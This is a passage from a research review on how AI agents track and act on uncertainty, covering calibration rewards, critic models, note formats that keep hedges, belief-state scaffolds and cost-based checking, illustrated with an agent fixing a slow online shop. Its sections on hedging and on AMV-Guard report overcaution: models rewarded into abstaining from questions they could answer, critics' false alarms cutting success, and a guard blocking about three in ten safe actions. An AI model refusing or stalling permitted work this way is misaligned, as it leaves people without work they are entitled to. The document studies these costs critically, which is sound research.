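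The results for the critics themselves are stronger. GPT-4.1, used as a critic without special training, wrongly flagged about two thirds of valid actions, while the trained critics wrongly flagged 15% to 18% of them. The trained critics were also better at detecting invented or unsupported details, and they led the agent to correct the action in at least 82% of the cases they caught.

CAST addresses the fault at step 3 more directly than the confidence rewards do, because it checks whether the agent had grounds for what it did. But its verdict is yes or no, so an agent can't use it to carry a conclusion forward at 70% confidence. The critic evaluates replies and tool calls, so an unsupported diagnosis could stay in the agent's reasoning until the agent acts on it. The models that produced the labels were also given the correct actions when these were available, so they may have labelled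 lucky guesses as justified too readily. Saeidi and colleagues report whether the trained agents completed more tasks, but not whether they made fewer unsupported assumptions.

### Whether stated doubt leads to more checking

In theory, a calibration reward should give an agent more reason to check its answer. Suppose the agent is 60% sure of its final answer and can run a test that reveals whether the answer is right, but has no time to find another. If the reward depends only on correctness, running the test doesn't raise the agent's average reward, because the answer stays the same. With Damani and colleagues' calibration reward, the agent can state 100% confidence if the test passes and 0% if it fails, which raises its average reward from 0.36 to 0.60.

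None of the confidence studies measured whether the trained agents ran more checks on doubtful claims, so whether agents learn to do this is an open question. In Hathidara's ALFWorld experiment, the agents completed between 18.9% and 20.3% of their tasks after training, compared with 20.1% before. Their forecasts improved, but the agents evidently didn't use them to avoid failure. The experiment is a weak test of whether agents check doubtful claims, because the agent's doubt was about the whole task and it may not have had a useful check to run.

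CAST provides stronger evidence of a change in behavior. When a critic rejected an action, trained agents kept it about half as often as untrained ones. However, responding to a critic's objection is easier than recognizing a doubtful action without help.

The incentive to check also weakens when checks are limited or penalized. Developers often limit an agent's steps, and one of Xuan and colleagues' baselines explicitly penalized excessive searches. In the example above, a test that reduced the reward by more than 0.24 would not be worth running, even if an error would be expensive for the customer. The reward would need to reflect that expense as well as the agent's accuracy.

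### Hedging, refusal and needless checks

Training a model to be cautious can make it too cautious. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes training models with a reward for answering "I don't know". Moderate rewards substantially reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, especially in larger models, and changing the size of the reward shifted the balance between avoiding wrong answers and preserving accuracy. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer 0 and abstaining 0.3, a model scores higher on average by abstaining whenever its chance of being right is below 30%.

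Such training may also leave a model stuck refusing questions that it could learn to answer. If the model abstains on every attempt at a question, all the attempts earn the same reward, and a method that learns by comparing the attempts' rewards can't learn anything from them.

Stating a confidence avoids some of this loss because a reader who can use the 60% answer still gets it. But an agent that attached a percentage to every line of its notes would fill its context window with numbers, mostly about unimportant claims. None of the confidence rewards discourages this, since they depend only on whether a number is accurate, not on whether anyone needed it.

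Unnecessary objections can also directly lower an agent's success rate. When Saeidi and colleagues paired Qwen3-32B with GPT-4.1 as its critic, average success on a single attempt fell from 31.7% to 22.8%, because false alarms led the agent to revise repeatedly. With the trained 4B critic, single-attempt success was 31.8%, about the same as without a critic, but success on four attempts in a row rose from 11.5% to 15.9%.

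Abstaining is rarely the right response when an agent has doubts partway through a task. If it is 60% sure that a database index is missing, it can check the query plan. Kalai and colleagues propose a scoring rule that allows for a right answer, a wrong answer or an abstention, and they acknowledge that it doesn't yet cover phrases such as "I would guess". It also gives no separate credit for checking, which is usually the best choice for an agent with tools.

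## Recording uncertainty and triggering checks outside the model

A developer who can't retrain a model can still change the scaffold around it. When the agent at the online shop writes "probably a missing index", the scaffold could store the guess in a form that keeps the "probably". It could also maintain a list of possible causes for the agent to revise, or stop the agent before it changes the live database and make it run a test. These approaches preserve different things and fail in different ways:

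| Scaffold | What it preserves | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written records | The certainty, source and date of a claim | A few extra words per note | The agent records a guess as fact, or ignores the label later |
| Explicit beliefs | Alternatives and open questions | Many more tokens, or special training | Growing confidence in a wrong belief looks like progress |
| Triggered checks | Nothing, but they bring new evidence before an action | Time, and some refused actions | The agent underestimates its doubt, so no check runs |

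### Certainty in a labelled field

The smallest change is to the format of the agent's notes. Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, proposes a record with four fields. At the shop, it might look like this:

```
CLAIM: The orders table is missing an index
SOURCE: Agent's reading of the slow-query list
CERTAINTY: hedged
AS_OF: step 3
```

The certainty field can be set to asserted, hedged, rumor or unverified. Kwon thought that a model shortening its notes drops whatever looks like an aside, and that it would be more likely to keep a labelled field because it looks more like content.

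To test this, Kwon wrote 60 claims in two versions, one with the source and certainty in labelled fields and one with the same words in brackets. A model compressed each claim as part of a set of eight notes, with a limit of 25 or 12 words for the whole set. A second copy of the model received only the compressed notes and classified each claim as stated as fact, stated with its qualification, or missing.

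With Claude Haiku 4.5, the qualification survived in 30.3% of cases in the labelled version and 14.4% in the bracketed one. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it survived in 56.1% and 40.8%. Kwon then wrote 60 new claims and published a prediction before testing them on Haiku. The difference between the two versions was 15.6 percentage points, close to the 15.9 points in Haiku's first test.

The results for Haiku at the 25-word limit show what happened to the rest:

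| Version | Kept with its qualification | Kept as plain fact | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled fields | 44% | 11% | 45% |
| Brackets | 21% | 28% | 52% |

The middle column matters most here because an agent that reads a guess as a fact has no reason to investigate again, while one that has lost a claim still can. Labels cut the rate of reading guesses as facts by more than half.

These limits are very tight, though. The two versions differed little when the limits were looser, so labels help mainly when an agent has to shorten its notes drastically. Both models also come from the same company, and even Sonnet lost the qualification or the whole claim in 44% of cases with labels.

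### Why labels help and length doesn't

The labelled notes were slightly longer than the bracketed ones, so Kwon wrote more versions to separate the possible reasons. The table gives the percentage-point change in how often the qualification survived.

| Change to the note | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Adding labels to words already on separate lines | +9.7 | +12.8 |
| Taking the words out of brackets | +6.7 | +12.8 |
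| Turning them into full sentences | +12.5 | +0.6 |
| Adding an irrelevant sentence | +0.8 | −10.3 |

Labels helped both models, while extra length didn't help either. Sonnet's results were worse with the irrelevant sentence, but this may not be a real effect, because scoring the same memories with a program that uses word lists showed a small improvement. The program also couldn't confirm that labels helped, because it doesn't recognise entries such as "CERTAINTY: rumor".

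Full sentences such as "This came from the slow-query list. It is unconfirmed" did about as well overall as labelled fields. The practical lesson is to state the uncertainty plainly, in either format. An advantage of labels is that a simple program can check them. It can check that the certainty field does not contain "asserted" when the source contains a hedge, and that the speaker or date field is not empty when the source gives that information.

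Kwon had earlier tried to repair ordinary notes. A program flagged missing qualifiers in eight of ten notes, and the model restored them in brackets. The next compression removed them again, so the repair changed none of the final results, though it used 23% more input tokens. The sample is small, but it illustrates the difficulty of making a correction survive every later rewrite.

A field also preserves only what the agent enters. In another ten-note trial, a model filled in all four fields every time and marked eight of the sources as rumor or hedged, but those sources contained cues it could use. An agent that has already wrongly concluded "root cause confirmed" would presumably enter "asserted", and the record would preserve the mistake. A label also doesn't guarantee caution later, since some models in Kwon's earlier work ignored an "unverified" tag.

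### Conflicting sources

Labelled fields worked worst when sources disagreed. In one example, the sales team said that the Helsinki office owned a customer relationship, while the account plan listed Berlin as the owner. The record has only one source field, so both statements went into it, and the model shortened them as it would any awkward phrase.

*Memory of Memory* (Qin and Lu, 2026) describes software that could help. It keeps a current value for each fact, but it can also mark that value as contested and store an alternative beside it. When later evidence settles which value is right, the software makes that value current and keeps the other as history.

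One test used 140 episodes in which two reports gave different locations for a household object and a later check settled which was right. The software recorded the conflict every time, and the agent answered correctly in 97.9% of cases after the check. With a store that kept all the text, the agent detected the conflict almost as often but answered correctly in only 57.1% of cases. Keeping old values also made mistakes reversible. When a user withdrew a wrong update without repeating the earlier value, the software restored that value in every case where it had applied the update, while a version that deleted old values could not restore any.

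These facts were simple and had obvious headings. In ordinary chat histories, the software missed updates that people mentioned in passing, or filed the same fact under several names. Using only its stored values, it answered 52.6% of questions about changed facts correctly, or 61.5% when a larger model extracted the facts. A diagnosis would be even harder to handle, because "missing index" and "locked table" would be treated as competing answers only if the agent had filed both under a heading like "cause of the slow page".

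### Checking a note against its source

Another option is to check each note before saving it. Kwon released a free program for this, also called FACTWASH. It finds the source sentence that shares the most words with the new note, then runs seven checks. Five look for a reversed denial or a missing "if", hedge, speaker or date. The other two look for a conclusion without the figures behind it and a total that no longer matches the stored figures. If no source sentence matches, the program marks the note as uncheckable.

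The checks use word lists, so they take almost no compute, but word lists work better for some checks than others. On text that other researchers had annotated, FACTWASH found 94% of negations, 66% of hedges and 49% of phrases that attribute a claim to someone. Negations are easier to list because English has a limited number of them, while people constantly find new ways to express doubt. When Kwon added forty phrases to the lists, detection rose from 25% to 92% on the examples that had inspired them. On a fresh set, detection was 14%, and three more rounds of additions raised it only to 29%.

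FACTWASH should therefore detect when "probably a missing index" becomes "cause: missing index". It could easily miss the same change if the agent had written "my sense is that it's the index", because "my sense is" was one of the phrases it failed to detect.

Even so, FACTWASH did better than a language model on real memories, flagging 19 of 20 misleading memories when Claude Sonnet 5 had caught only 10 of them. About a quarter of FACTWASH's flags were false alarms. On the Enron emails, about two thirds were, because dropped hedges in those emails seldom mattered. When the phrasing was deliberately unusual, Claude Haiku 4.5 did better than FACTWASH, finding 92% of the problems compared with 58%.

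Combining the word lists with a language model didn't work on real memories. Kwon let a model add flags to memories that the word lists had passed, and all three flags it added were wrong. In the released version, the optional model can only withdraw flags, which reduces false alarms but doesn't catch anything the word lists missed.

FACTWASH compares a note with its source but can't check whether the source was right. An agent that writes "the cause is a missing index" at step 3, without hedging, passes every check even if the claim is wrong. A memory that was true when the agent saved it but went out of date a month later also passes.

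### A belief state that the agent keeps revising

A note can preserve a hedge without giving the agent any reason to act on it. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Memory*, describe PoS (short for "Progression of States"), a scaffold that keeps open questions in front of the agent. It replaces the raw history with a belief state, a structured description of how things appear to stand. PoS works in four steps:

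1. The agent records the relevant objects, their condition and how they relate, with a source and a confidence for each entry. It also lists what it still needs to find out and what it still needs to achieve. At the shop, the entries might include "orders table: missing an index, 70%, from slow-query list", "cause not confirmed" and "page still slow".
2. The agent chooses the most valuable open item and takes an action to address it.
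3. The agent drafts a new belief state from the result. A separate model call, the Belief Sentinel, looks for contradictions and unsupported entries, and the agent revises the draft before PoS saves it.
4. PoS calculates whether the agent has stopped getting anywhere. If it has, PoS restricts what the agent may do next.

Luo and colleagues call the condition in step 4 "belief trapping". To detect it, PoS calculates a health score over the most recent steps:

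$$H = 1 - \max_{X}\left[P_X \cdot \max(S, R)\right]$$

Here *X* is either the open questions or the open aims, and *P* is the share of them that have stayed open throughout. *S* is the share of steps without progress, and *R* measures how often the situation repeats. If the agent's only question has stayed open for five steps, four of those steps brought no progress, and the situation repeated half the time, the health score is 1 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.2. PoS intervenes when the score falls to a set threshold.

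The intervention depends on how the agent is stuck. PoS blocks an action that keeps having no effect, breaks a repeating cycle, or directs a wandering agent back to the open item. If that item is a question, the next action must also produce evidence that could distinguish between the possible answers. For example, an agent that has tried three indexes would have to look for something that could rule indexes out. Replacing these specific restrictions with a general request to recover worsened results on all four benchmarks.

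The table gives success rates in percent with Qwen3.7-Plus. The third column covers software system failures, which are closest to the shop's problem.

| Version | Household tasks (ALFWorld) | Long-context tasks (LOCA-Bench) | Software failures (RCA-100) | Medical diagnosis (ClinDiag) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history, no PoS | 62.7 | 43.6 | 24.3 | 38.9 |
| PoS | 88.8 | 56.4 | 38.8 | 45.0 |
| PoS without the consistency check | 73.9 | 44.6 | 31.1 | 44.5 |
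| PoS without detection and recovery | 73.1 | 48.2 | 34.0 | 42.4 |

PoS also beat four other ways of managing an agent's history with each of the three models tested. Removing either the consistency check or the recovery step lowered the scores, although removing the consistency check barely affected the medical diagnosis scores.

On the software failures, PoS solved 40 of 103 cases and the plain agent solved 25, but PoS used about 1.8 million tokens per case, compared with 356,000 for the plain agent. PoS therefore used about three times as many tokens for each correct diagnosis. The comparison does not show whether the plain agent could have done as well by using the same number of tokens over several attempts.

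PoS may also miss cases where an agent treats an uncertain conclusion as settled. On diagnostic tasks, it counts a large enough change in confidence as progress, so an agent whose confidence that the missing index was the cause rose from 70% to 95% without any new evidence would look healthy unless the Sentinel flagged the change. If the agent marked the cause as confirmed, the question would leave the list and no longer lower the health score. The Sentinel runs on the same model as the agent, so it may well accept the same bad argument. The main results measure task completion, not the accuracy of the agents' beliefs, so they are better evidence that PoS gets agents unstuck than that it keeps their confidence reasonable.

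### Shared evidence and competing hypotheses

PoS writes its beliefs in words, so an alternative can still disappear when the agent revises them. *LAMB* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by storing beliefs as lists of numbers that a model learns to update and read. One part, shared by all the hypotheses, is for evidence the agent has gathered, such as the fact that the laptop is not in the dresser. Eight other parts hold competing hypotheses, each with a weight, such as the laptop being on the bed or in a drawer.

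After every action, LAMB compares how well the hypotheses predicted the result. For hypothesis *i* out of *K*, the evidence score is

$$\epsilon_i = \ell_i - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} \ell_j,$$

where ℓ is the logarithm of the probability that the hypothesis gave to what happened. With just two hypotheses, suppose the agent opens a drawer and finds it empty. One hypothesis gave this an 80% chance and the other 10%. Their logarithms are −0.22 and −2.30, so their scores are +1.04 and −1.04. A trained network then uses these scores to update the hypotheses and recalculates their weights. A surprising result therefore counts against the hypothesis that failed to predict it, even if that hypothesis was the favorite.

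Ding and colleagues trained a Qwen3-8B agent with this memory and compared it with PABU, a trained method that summarises progress in words. LAMB completed 92.5% of ALFWorld tasks within 30 actions, while PABU completed 86.5%. In ScienceWorld, a text-based science game, LAMB completed 83.5% of tasks and PABU 61.5%. A fifth of PABU's actions in ALFWorld repeated something that had already failed, while none of LAMB's did.

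It's less clear how much the competing hypotheses contributed. Removing them lowered success within 50 actions from 95.5% to 90.5%, and removing the shared part lowered it to 93.5%, a drop of four tasks out of 200. Replacing the whole design with an unstructured memory of the same size lowered it to 51.5%. Gemini 3 Flash completed 97.5% of the ALFWorld tasks from the full history without special training, so a stronger model may not need any of this in a simple setting.

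LAMB uses about 4,000 input tokens per ALFWorld task, compared with 297,000 for an untrained Qwen3-8B reading its full history. But its training relies on a simulator that reveals the true state of the world, which isn't available for a failing online shop. People also can't read the numbers LAMB stores, whereas an engineer could see "missing index, 70%" in a PoS record and object to it. The design doesn't guarantee that the shared part contains only confirmed facts.

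PCE, a planner for simulated household agents presented at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2026, collects the assumptions scattered through a model's reasoning and arranges them in a readable decision tree, with an action at the end of each branch. It then scores each branch by how likely its assumptions are, how much the action would help and how much effort it would take. For the shop, one branch might be "index missing, so add it" and another "table locked, so move the reporting job". The tree can't include a cause that never appeared in the model's reasoning, so it doesn't help an agent that has considered only indexes.

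### Reflection when confidence is low

The simplest rule for triggering a check is a confidence threshold. In *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), the agent saves its confidence in memory with a written explanation. If its confidence falls below a set level, it stops to reflect before it acts. The explanation can direct that reflection better than a number alone. For example, "70%, because I haven't seen the query plan" suggests looking at the query plan next.

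This method, known as AUQ, depends on the agent having low confidence when it is likely to be wrong. The search agents in *Last Step Matters* had an average confidence of 77%, although most of their runs failed. An agent with that level of confidence would pass a 75% threshold and continue.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LProp*, tested AUQ against their own method in a simple handoff. One model answered a question using private evidence, and a second then received the result together with new public evidence. With Mistral-7B, AUQ's uncertainty scores were worse than chance at identifying wrong answers on three of four question sets, with an AUROC as low as 0.37. A rule that spent its checks on the least confident answers would then have checked the wrong ones. The scores were more useful with Qwen3-8B:

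| Questions | Answer score, AUQ | Answer score, LProp | AUROC, AUQ | AUROC, LProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes or no) | 0.748 | 0.831 | 0.704 | 0.796 |
| StrategyQA (yes or no) | 0.675 | 0.725 | 0.601 | 0.687 |
| MMLU mathematics | 0.892 | 0.895 | 0.667 | 0.810 |
| HotpotQA (several facts) | 0.513 | 0.525 | 0.593 | 0.747 |

LProp doesn't wait for low confidence. It passes on several candidate answers, each with a weight and part of the model's internal activity, and revises the weights whenever new evidence arrives. In its simplest form, the new weight of candidate *i* is

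$$w_i^{\text{new}} \propto w_i \, e^{\rho_i},$$

where ρ is a trained network's estimate of how strongly the evidence supports that candidate. Suppose the agent at the shop hands over "missing index" at 70% and "locked table" at 30%. The log showing that the page is slow only in the afternoon might score −1 for the index and +1 for the lock. The weights would become 24% and 76%, so the receiving agent would start from the lock.

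LProp addresses a weakness of SAUP and UProp, which estimate uncertainty but don't use it to change an answer. It also used 61% fewer tokens than AUQ on average, because it doesn't write out reflections. When Shi and colleagues replaced the internal activity with either probabilities alone or a short written summary, LProp corrected fewer errors. This supports their earlier argument that handing off only a result loses useful information.

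But LProp has no rule for seeking evidence. In the experiment, the new evidence arrived regardless of how uncertain the model was. LProp also needs separate training for each model and access to the model's internal activity, which developers of closed models don't usually offer. Its list of candidates is fixed at the handoff, so if "locked table" isn't on the shop's list, LProp can at most use the afternoon log to move weight to a general "other" entry.

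### When a check is worth its cost

A single confidence threshold does not account for what the agent is about to do. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, give the example of a shipping address that an agent saved sixty days ago with a confidence of 0.72. That may be good enough for posting printed documents but not for sending something valuable. The memory is identical in both cases, so a score based on the memory alone cannot distinguish them.

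Their model gives the agent three choices: act, check first, or decline. The shop shows how the best choice changes with the level of doubt. The agent is about to add an index to the live database, and these are the costs:

- Acting on a wrong diagnosis loses 100 minutes.
- Declining, and handing the problem to an engineer, loses 20 minutes.
- A check takes 2 minutes and gives the right verdict 90% of the time, whether the diagnosis is right or wrong.

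Suppose the diagnosis has a 30% chance of being wrong. If the agent acts at once, it loses 30 minutes on average. If it runs the check first, then in 100 such cases the check clears 3 of the 30 wrong diagnoses and 63 of the 70 correct ones, leaving 34 cases for the engineer. The average loss is then 11.8 minutes, made up of 2 for the check, 3 for the wrong diagnoses it cleared and 6.8 for the engineer.

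| Chance the diagnosis is wrong | Act now | Decline | Check first | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3.0 | 20.0 | 4.8 | Act |
| 30% | 30.0 | 20.0 | 11.8 | Check |
| 80% | 80.0 | 20.0 | 22.0 | Decline |

In general, checking beats acting when the chance of being wrong, *p*, satisfies

$$p > \frac{c + k(1-r)}{hr - k(2r-1)},$$

where *c* is the cost of the check, *k* the cost of declining, *h* the harm from a wrong action and *r* the reliability of the check. With the shop's numbers, the threshold is 4/74, or about 5.4%. Below that level of doubt, the agent should simply add the index. Above about 62%, it should hand over the problem without checking. At 80%, even a reassuring result would leave too much doubt to act on, so the check only wastes two minutes.

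On a test copy, where a mistake wastes five minutes, acting on a conclusion that has a 30% chance of being wrong loses a minute and a half on average, so a two-minute check isn't worthwhile.

A check has value in this model only if its result could change what the agent does. An agent that looks up a record and takes the same action whatever it finds still has a 30% chance of being wrong, and has lost two minutes. Some agents in SafeActBench may have done something close to this when they called the right tool and then acted without the missing record.

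Under this rule, an overconfident agent that estimates a 3% chance of error when the true figure is 30% skips the check and loses 30 minutes on average instead of 11.8. Wang and colleagues' scaffold, AMV-Guard, therefore estimates the chance of error from past results and a memory's age, source and consistency with other memories, rather than using the agent's stated confidence directly. This cut calibration error from 32 points to 8.

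AMV-Guard steps in only when an action would change something. It lists the facts that the action depends on, estimates how likely each is to be wrong, and calculates the value of every available check. It runs the most valuable one and recalculates after each result. If no single check is worthwhile, it considers pairs, because two checks can justify an action when neither could alone. In one development setting, considering pairs raised the share of safe actions that AMV-Guard approved from 17% to 100%.

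Wang and colleagues tested it in ToolSandbox, a simulated set of phone and messaging tools, after changing some facts in the agent's memory. The last column includes actions the agent proposed after revising its plan.

| Policy | Harmful actions approved (%) | Average cost of checks | Cases ending in an approved action (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always act | 66.7 | 0 | 100.0 |
| Run every check | 23.7 | 1.98 | 62.7 |
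| Fixed policy with the same information | 0.0 | 1.84 | 38.8 |
| AMV-Guard | 0.0 | 1.22 | 44.2 |

AMV-Guard did a third less checking than the fixed policy. It approved an action in only 44% of cases, but two thirds of the proposed actions were harmful, and it approved every safe one. Running every check wasn't enough to prevent harm, probably because some checks gave wrong results and some facts had no check. AMV-Guard could decline to approve an action in those cases.

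The zero applies only to errors in the facts AMV-Guard assessed. When bad plans and misread instructions were also counted, 7% of runs still ended in harm. In AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, a simplified version of AMV-Guard cut harmful approvals from 19% to 8%. But it also stopped about three in ten safe actions, and the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 35.5% to 28%.

At the shop, someone would have to supply the costs and the reliability of each check. AMV-Guard would also have to identify that adding the index depends on the diagnosis from step 3. It can't check an assumption it never lists, and assumptions an agent already treats as facts are probably among the easiest to leave out.

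### Cheap checks on every action

Some checks are so fast that they can be run without first estimating how uncertain the agent is. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) uses ordinary programs, rather than a second model, to test whether an agent's command or code edit is valid as written. For a shell command, the verifier checks that the syntax is correct, that the program exists and that it accepts the options given. On 9,930 commands, this caught 95.8% of the invalid ones and wrongly flagged 10% of the valid ones. Checking only the syntax and whether the program exists caught half of the invalid commands with no false alarms. A typical check took less than three milliseconds.

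Code editing is an example of why it helps to check before acting. If an agent asks to replace lines 40 to 52 of a file that has gained a line at the top since the agent read it, the edit overwrites the wrong code without an error message. In Althoubi's tests, such shifts silently corrupted 99.1% of files when edits used line numbers. When edits instead quoted the code to be replaced and required an exact match, they failed visibly.

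This is a small case of an agent relying on something it saw earlier that may no longer be true. Quoting the old code makes the edit depend on a check of that assumption. Althoubi extended the idea with a program that refuses any edit whose location is ambiguous. It made one silent error in 8,320 trials, but on files that had changed, it applied only 51% of single edits, compared with 98% for a more permissive method. After a refusal, the agent usually has to look at the file once more.

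The errors in these tests were artificial, so the tests don't show how often real agents make them. The checks also can't be used to tell whether the reason for an action is correct. For example, a correctly written command to add an index passes even if the page is slow for some other reason.
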